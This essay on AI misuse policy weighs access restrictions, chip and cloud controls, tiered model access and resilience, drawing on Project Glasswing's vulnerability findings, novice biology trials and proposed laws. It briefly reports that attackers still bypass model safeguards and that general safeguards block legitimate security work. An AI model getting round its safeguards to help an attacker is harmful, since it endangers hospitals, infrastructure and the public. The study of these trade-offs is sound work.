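But a truck bomb needs about as much fertiliser now as it did in 1995, whereas better methods cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability by about two-thirds each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that officials who want to detect everyone training models of a certain ability will have to monitor ever more computing power. Chips also work for years, while a bomber needs new ingredients for every bomb.

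Toner concludes that export controls are useless for stopping someone with eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting how many organisations can build the largest data centres. Chip controls are therefore better suited to rivalry between governments than to preventing terrorism. They are also unlikely to expose a plot the way the German shop did in 2015, because a person who buys a few graphics cards looks like any other customer.

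People who rent computing power are easier to check than people who buy chips. Anderljung and Hazell note that cloud companies probably already screen customers to comply with American trade restrictions, and could extend the checks to others likely to misuse computing power.

### Hosted models and DNA suppliers

A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests much as a DNA supplier screens orders. It can check who is asking, refuse to answer, and repair a weakness for every customer at once. People who misuse the model also have to return to the company for each use, as a booter's customers do, so the company can cut them off.

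Requests to a model are harder to judge than orders for DNA, because DNA orders can be checked against lists of dangerous sequences and there is no such list of dangerous questions. Malicious requests are also rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It will flag about 1,050 innocent requests for every malicious one it catches. A DNA company can have a specialist look at each match, but a popular AI service would have far too many flagged requests to do the same.

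Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging customers by their requests over time rather than judging each request separately. They also suggest keeping the details of detection private, as tax authorities do. Hendrycks and colleagues would let verified virologists ask questions that anonymous users can't. They report that some AI systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. But Bengio and colleagues find that attackers still succeed at a high rate despite recent progress.

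If one DNA company rejects a customer, they can try another that doesn't screen. In AI, a user may instead be able to download a free model and remove its safeguards. A law requiring every DNA company to screen orders would close most of the gap, but a similar law for AI companies could not close it once someone had published an equally capable model. This makes DNA screening more valuable, because it can stop a buyer whichever AI model they used, if any.

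### AI bug-finding and older security tools

Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as the latest of many tools for finding software flaws. In their view, fuzzers helped defenders more than attackers, and AI has helped defenders too. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025. AI can also help convert old code into safer languages, like the one that reduced flaws in Android.

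However, a fuzzer usually shows only that a program crashes, and someone skilled then has to turn the crash into an attack. AI agents can do some of that work too, so they may help many people for whom a fuzzer was useless. They can also leave a hospital less time to install a patch. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) already treats the threats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model as urgent, and managing them as crucial preparation for the next generation.

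A company that hosts a model can give it to defenders first, which nobody could do with a free fuzzer. The older tools are therefore an encouraging precedent for firms that write and update their own software, but a poor one for hospitals and schools, which Kapoor and Narayanan accept are at real risk.

### Would resilience arrive in time?

Resilience may never get enough money because, as with software repairs, much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Bengio and colleagues list a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI and up to £4 million in British government grants, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that will share it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is bad at passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating agencies,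 all of which resilience requires. They think this is partly why controlling a few AI companies looks so attractive.

It may also take too long. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by a member of Bernardi's group, cites road safety as a precedent. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and drink-driving laws reduced deaths even as the number of cars grew. But deaths began to fall only around 1970, decades after cars became common, while the adaptation buffer for an AI capability may last only a year or two.

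Supporters of resilience can answer that restrictions don't remove the need for it. If a restriction fails after two years, hospitals will still need the same patches and vaccines, and will be better off if someone has spent those two years developing them. Governments can speed up the work with tax credits, liability rules or purchase guarantees like Project BioShield's. Hendrycks and colleagues expect politicians to be more willing to pay once AI is prominent and the economy is growing faster.

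**One biological attack could be intolerable.** Vaccines and treatments come too late for the first victims, which is the best reason to restrict AI that could help make a pathogen. But if a restriction only delays the spread of this capability, it removes the danger only during the delay. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2 percent a year once the capability is widely available, and that better defences would halve this chance but take two years to build.

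| Policy | Chance of a catastrophe within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Neither | 33% |
| Two-year delay | 30% |
| Better defences | 20% |
| Both | 17% |

The delay lowers the chance by about three percentage points whether or not anyone builds the defences. In this example, the defences lower it much more because they last, but only if they halve the danger. If they cut the danger by only a tenth, they would lower the chance no more than the delay does. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can intervene at those points. This is a good reply, though it relies partly on other restrictions.

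**Several threats may arrive together.** Toner admits she doesn't like our chances if new kinds of attack, economic disruption and international turmoil all come within a few years. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly improve the hacking ability of models people already have, leaving defenders no time to adapt.

Restriction has the advantage that one company's safeguards can cover both biology and hacking, while protecting computers and cleaning the air are separate projects. But a leak of that company's model would create both dangers at once. Some preparations also work against many threats. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure companies keep the ability to operate without AI and that emergency services prepare backup communications. Both would be useful after an attack,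 an accident or a storm.

### Who would control access?

Whoever decides who may use the best models has a great deal of power. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that blanket or permanent limits could centralise power and make society less resilient, and recommends milder limits instead, such as giving defenders access first. Anderljung and Hazell add that academics would find it harder to examine the best models' flaws without access to them. Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build, publish and research, because AI won't be the last powerful dual-use technology.

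Narrow restrictions reduce these dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume a developer partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm, rather than require developers to get a government licence. Their proposed ban on publishing expert-level virology models would affect far fewer people than a ban on all open-weight models, at least for now. But general-purpose models may become expert in virology along with everything else, and the ban would then cover most of the best models unless developers could remove that skill.

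### How well has anyone tested resilience?

Nobody has shown how much most resilience measures reduce harm from AI, and most of the evidence comes from older threats that didn't involve AI. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts "uneven and largely untested." Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study that suggests attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

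Bernardi and colleagues suggest ways to adapt to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control over AI, but make no claims about the merits of particular measures. They want society to assess what each one achieves, then expand, change or drop it. The blog post on resilience describes the dispute over open release versus restriction as largely "a battle of ideology rather than empirics," with no strong evidence for either side.

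Jackson doesn't provide that evidence either. The RAND paper is mostly about accidents. It compares two imaginary competitors, one of which adopts advanced AI later but is assumed to lose 5 percent less to accidents and disruption. In this comparison, the latecomer gains more overall in the long run. Jackson bases the recommendations largely on civil defence and the response to the September 2001 attacks, and says COVID-19 showed how difficult it is to build resilience.

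*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that it is hard to prepare for unknown incidents. But many known weaknesses are easier to test. Without waiting for an attack, a health service could time how long its hospitals take to restore their systems from backups, and officials could send disguised orders to DNA companies, as Esvelt did.

### The facts in dispute

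The four positions depend on facts that researchers could partly establish, such as how long a dangerous capability stays with a few companies. If it takes five years to spread, Hendrycks and colleagues' controls could prevent a lot of harm, but if it takes five months, Kapoor and Narayanan are right that preparing for its spread is more urgent. Toner's approach also depends on how quickly defenders can act, since a one-year buffer is enough to repair a browser but not to replace every old hospital scanner.

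The answer also depends on what would-be attackers lack. Limits on AI help most if many people have the materials and practical skill for an attack but not the knowledge. If materials and skill are the main obstacles, governments would do better to control DNA and laboratory supplies. Anderljung and Hazell's targeted restrictions depend on whether companies can tell would-be attackers from scientists and security professionals who ask similar questions.

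Trials can measure how much a model helps a novice, and companies can record how often their filters block legitimate users. It is much harder to find out how many people would attempt a catastrophic attack if they could, and that number matters most for deciding how much freedom to give up.

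## Has limiting access to AI models given defenders time?

Limiting access has given selected defenders a head start of a few months, which they used mainly to find software flaws. Programmers have been much slower to fix them. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 so that chosen organisations could search their software first. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, who had patched 629. It is harder to say what limiting access has achieved in biology, because the best laboratory trial found little sign that mid-2025 AI models helped novices.

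### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 November 2026. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against helping with computer attacks or dangerous biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This tiered access began with the previous generation in June, when Anthropic gave a small group of partners Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable 5's restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

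Security professionals can also apply for looser safeguards on Anthropic's other models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes three levels. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access also covers authorised attempts to break into a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a few organisations that test safety systems.

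Anthropic tried the first two levels on 50 tasks from a cybersecurity benchmark, using its Opus 5.5 model.

| Who is asking | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|
| General user | 50 of 50 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. At that access level, protection depends on which customers Anthropic chooses and on any monitoring it does afterwards. The case of the anthrax letters suggests that vetting can fail.

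Tiered access also makes legitimate work harder for people who don't apply. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on the company's general models block most cybersecurity work, and that the company is still trying to stop them from interfering with secure programming. A hospital technician who asks a model for help checking whether a flaw is real may be refused, just as a criminal would be.

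OpenAI has run a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. Anthropic first gave Mythos to large organisations, whereas OpenAI let individual security workers verify their identity and companies apply on behalf of their teams. The two approaches have since become more alike. On 1 September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level on its own cybersecurity risk scale and that only trusted testers would have access to the model's strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

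### How long the head start lasted

Project Glasswing is the clearest test so far of Toner's adaptation buffer, because it was meant to give defenders a new capability before attackers had it. Anthropic launched the project on 7 April 2026 and gave its partners an early version of Mythos. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counts twelve major technology companies among the first partners. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

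These partners were the only ones with a model of this class for nine weeks. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The safeguards may have improved quickly, but Anthropic and OpenAI were also both hoping to go public soon, which gives a company a strong reason not to withhold its best product from most customers for long.

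Fable's release did not completely end the defenders' head start, because its safeguards are meant to withhold the skills that an attacker would want. But people can bypass safeguards, so some attackers probably gained part of the capability in June. By the time of OpenAI's announcement about Astra, less than five months after Glasswing began, at least two companies had models that they considered too dangerous to release without special limits on hacking.

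The head start matters less if attackers already had tools that were nearly as good. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at turning flaws into attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute supports part of this claim. It reported that the early version of Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

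Other models were improving quickly too. The best language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). If Schneier is right, Glasswing gave its partners more in free help and publicity than in a lead over attackers. The Institute's result suggests they did have a lead, at least in carrying out an attack from start to finish.

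Restricting access to a model gives defenders a head start that lasts, at most, until an open-weight model matches it, because nobody can check who uses open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. At that pace, an open-weight model would have matched Fable 5 by about September 2026. If the lag were a year, that would happen in June 2027.

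Three months may underestimate the lag for hacking. Epoch AI's figure combines many tests of general ability, and a model can do well on those without being equally good at long, difficult attacks. The figure also counts from the closed model's release, so it leaves out the extra time that defenders with access get when a company keeps a model private first. For Mythos this added nine weeks, which is a large increase if the usual lag is three months but a small one if it is a year.

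In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of these companies sell AI or security products and benefit when customers hurry, but their forecast is consistent with how quickly OpenAI followed Anthropic.

### What defenders did with the time

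Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than was possible a year earlier. In the first month they found more than 10,000 that they or Anthropic considered serious. Cloudflare, which carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Between April and July, the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger, because only some partners answered its survey.

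Companies that control their own software could also fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Firefox updates itself for most users, so they are safer without doing anything. This kind of hardening worked best in the past, and it is Glasswing's best result.

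But the figure of 129,000 flaws found doesn't show how many were fixed. The most complete public figures on fixes are for open-source software, which Anthropic searches for flaws itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results on a dashboard, and Coopersmith (2026) recorded what it showed in May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
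|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched rose from 6 to 12 percent between the two dates, but the backlog tripled because they received more than six new reports for every flaw they patched. Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more, which is far longer than any estimate of the head start.

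Most of the delay comes from a lack of people. Anthropic found that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Checking is also slow, and by November outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws. They confirmed that 94 percent of those they reviewed were real.

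Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the project since it began and thinks the results are poor. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's detailed ledger of individual flaws marks only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September. The ledger has probably fallen behind, because the dashboard's total of fixed flaws rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Anthropic may also be undercounting, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

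Garrity's doubts about how serious the flaws are are more convincing. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent as serious. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, the maintainers of cURL rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor ones, and had not yet assessed the other nine. A count of flaws therefore overstates how much danger Glasswing has removed.

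VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. It could equally be a sign of success, since attackers should not be able to use flaws that defenders find and fix first. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have found without Glasswing.

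Others may be finding the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and the ledger now lists more than 1,600 findings as duplicates, though some of those may be repeat reports from Anthropic's own searches. If honest researchers come across the same flaws within months, criminals with good models can too, and finding a flaw protects nobody while it waits in Anthropic's queue.

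When it announced new help for defenders in October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Nobody has measured whether the project led to fewer successful attacks, the outcome that matters most.

### Who was left out

Glasswing began with the companies whose software most people use, which was a sensible way to protect many people with a few dozen partners. But the organisations with the best security teams therefore got the best new tool first. Even after the expansion, partners came from only a small minority of countries.

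Open-source maintainers received the reports but lacked the staff to deal with them. Anthropic pays outside firms to check many of its findings and supports a programme that helps maintainers sort through reports. The scanning service it launched in October offers free searches to any open-source project that signs up. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the work of checking to the maintainers, and cURL's experience supports this objection. A project with two volunteers may be better off with five confirmed reports, each with a tested repair, than with 50 reports it has to investigate.

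Hospitals, schools and water companies mostly got more patches to install, when many were already behind on installing them. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't show this problem, because it counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer releases a patch, even if few users have installed it.

Anthropic started a programme for critical infrastructure in October, six months after Glasswing began. The company sends engineers and offers its models to people who protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. This suits organisations short of skilled staff much better than another list of flaws would. The programme is too recent to judge, and it started after OpenAI had announced a model with comparable risks.

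### A weakness in cryptography

AI companies have also kept details of a discovery secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, are withholding their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop attacks that exploit such weaknesses.

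The companies combined this restriction with hardening by urging everyone to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their own systems over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

The US government had started the public campaign three days earlier, when the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), British officials confirmed that the discovery affects cryptography now in use but saw no immediate threat. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the American guidance in Anthropic's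 *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

Unlike the export limits of the 1990s, this restriction doesn't weaken anyone's encryption. Officials and companies are withholding a method of attack while encouraging everyone to use stronger protection. Once defenders know which protections to adopt, they can switch without knowing how to break the old ones.

In July, Anthropic had followed a different policy and published two other attacks on cryptography that its models had helped find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither affected any system in use. Publishing them could therefore help designers without putting anyone at risk. Together, the two decisions amount to a reasonable rule of publishing when nobody depends on the broken method and delaying when many people do.

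Secrecy will help only if it lasts until the switch is complete. Two companies found the weaknesses independently within months, so a third could too, and rivals now know from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies concede that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. Switching can also take a long time. In 2015, many websites still accepted weak keys from the 1990s.

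It is already too late to protect some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages now to read once they can decrypt them. A bank that changes its encryption next year will protect its future messages, but not those already copied.

Withholding details has made it harder for organisations to decide what to do first. Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods or said whether the discovery breaks or only weakens them. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes increasingly dire speculation in the absence of details, including fears that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the two most common families of public-key encryption were affected. Knowing whether that is true would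 help a small company with one security engineer set its priorities.

The newer methods may not be a permanent answer either. Johnson reports that Anthropic recently published separate papers describing theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum methods. The weaknesses do not seem serious enough to stop anyone from using the methods, and the NSA has announced no plan to abandon the one it recommends. But the papers are a reason to build systems whose encryption is easy to replace, which the NSA also urged, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). An organisation that can change its encryption in a week needs much less warning than one that takes five years.

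### What models add in a laboratory

In biology, the value of limiting access depends on how much a model helps an untrained person. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks in a real laboratory that together resemble the work of virus researchers.

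Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was on a task where 68.8 percent succeeded with a model and 55.3 percent without one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

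Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have slightly reduced novices' chance of success or more than doubled it. Only nine people completed the whole sequence, too few for the trial to have detected a moderate benefit on that measure.

Models help far more with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The difference between the two studies fits Aum Shinrikyo's failure, which also came mainly from a lack of practical skill.

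Both studies describe models that are now old. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after their trial ended, and AI companies had released better models by then. Newer models might be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph or a description, the task for which a novice most needs an experienced colleague. Repeating the same trial with each new generation of models would show whether the gap between on-screen and laboratory results is closing.

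For now, restricting which biological questions AI models answer probably prevents little harm from complete novices, because most of them would fail even without the restrictions. The restrictions may prevent more harm from people with some training, whom neither study was designed to test. Governments have made limited use of any time the restrictions have given them, since neither the United States nor the European Union yet requires every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

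### What governments require and propose

AI companies have held these models back voluntarily, and no law requires them to continue. Existing rules mostly cover how developers manage risk, while the main proposals would give governments more say over which models companies release.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks |
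| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act, United States | Proposed | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, United States | Proposed | Developers of advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, United States | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for some harm to third parties |
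| China's export controls | Draft | Limits on exporting 23 AI technologies |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three American proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which could lengthen defenders' head start by stopping a company from ending it early for commercial reasons. This requirement would do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model's weights, because Americans could still download them.

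China could do more about that, since its companies make the best open-weight models. But the draft export rules that its commerce ministry published in October 2026 exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). They would also simplify licences for new open-source exports and let foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. Exempting published models is realistic, but because the rules would also make it easier to export new ones, they would probably do little to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

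Legislation is also slow compared with the technology. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, whereas OpenAI announced a model that warranted similar precautions less than five months after Glasswing began.
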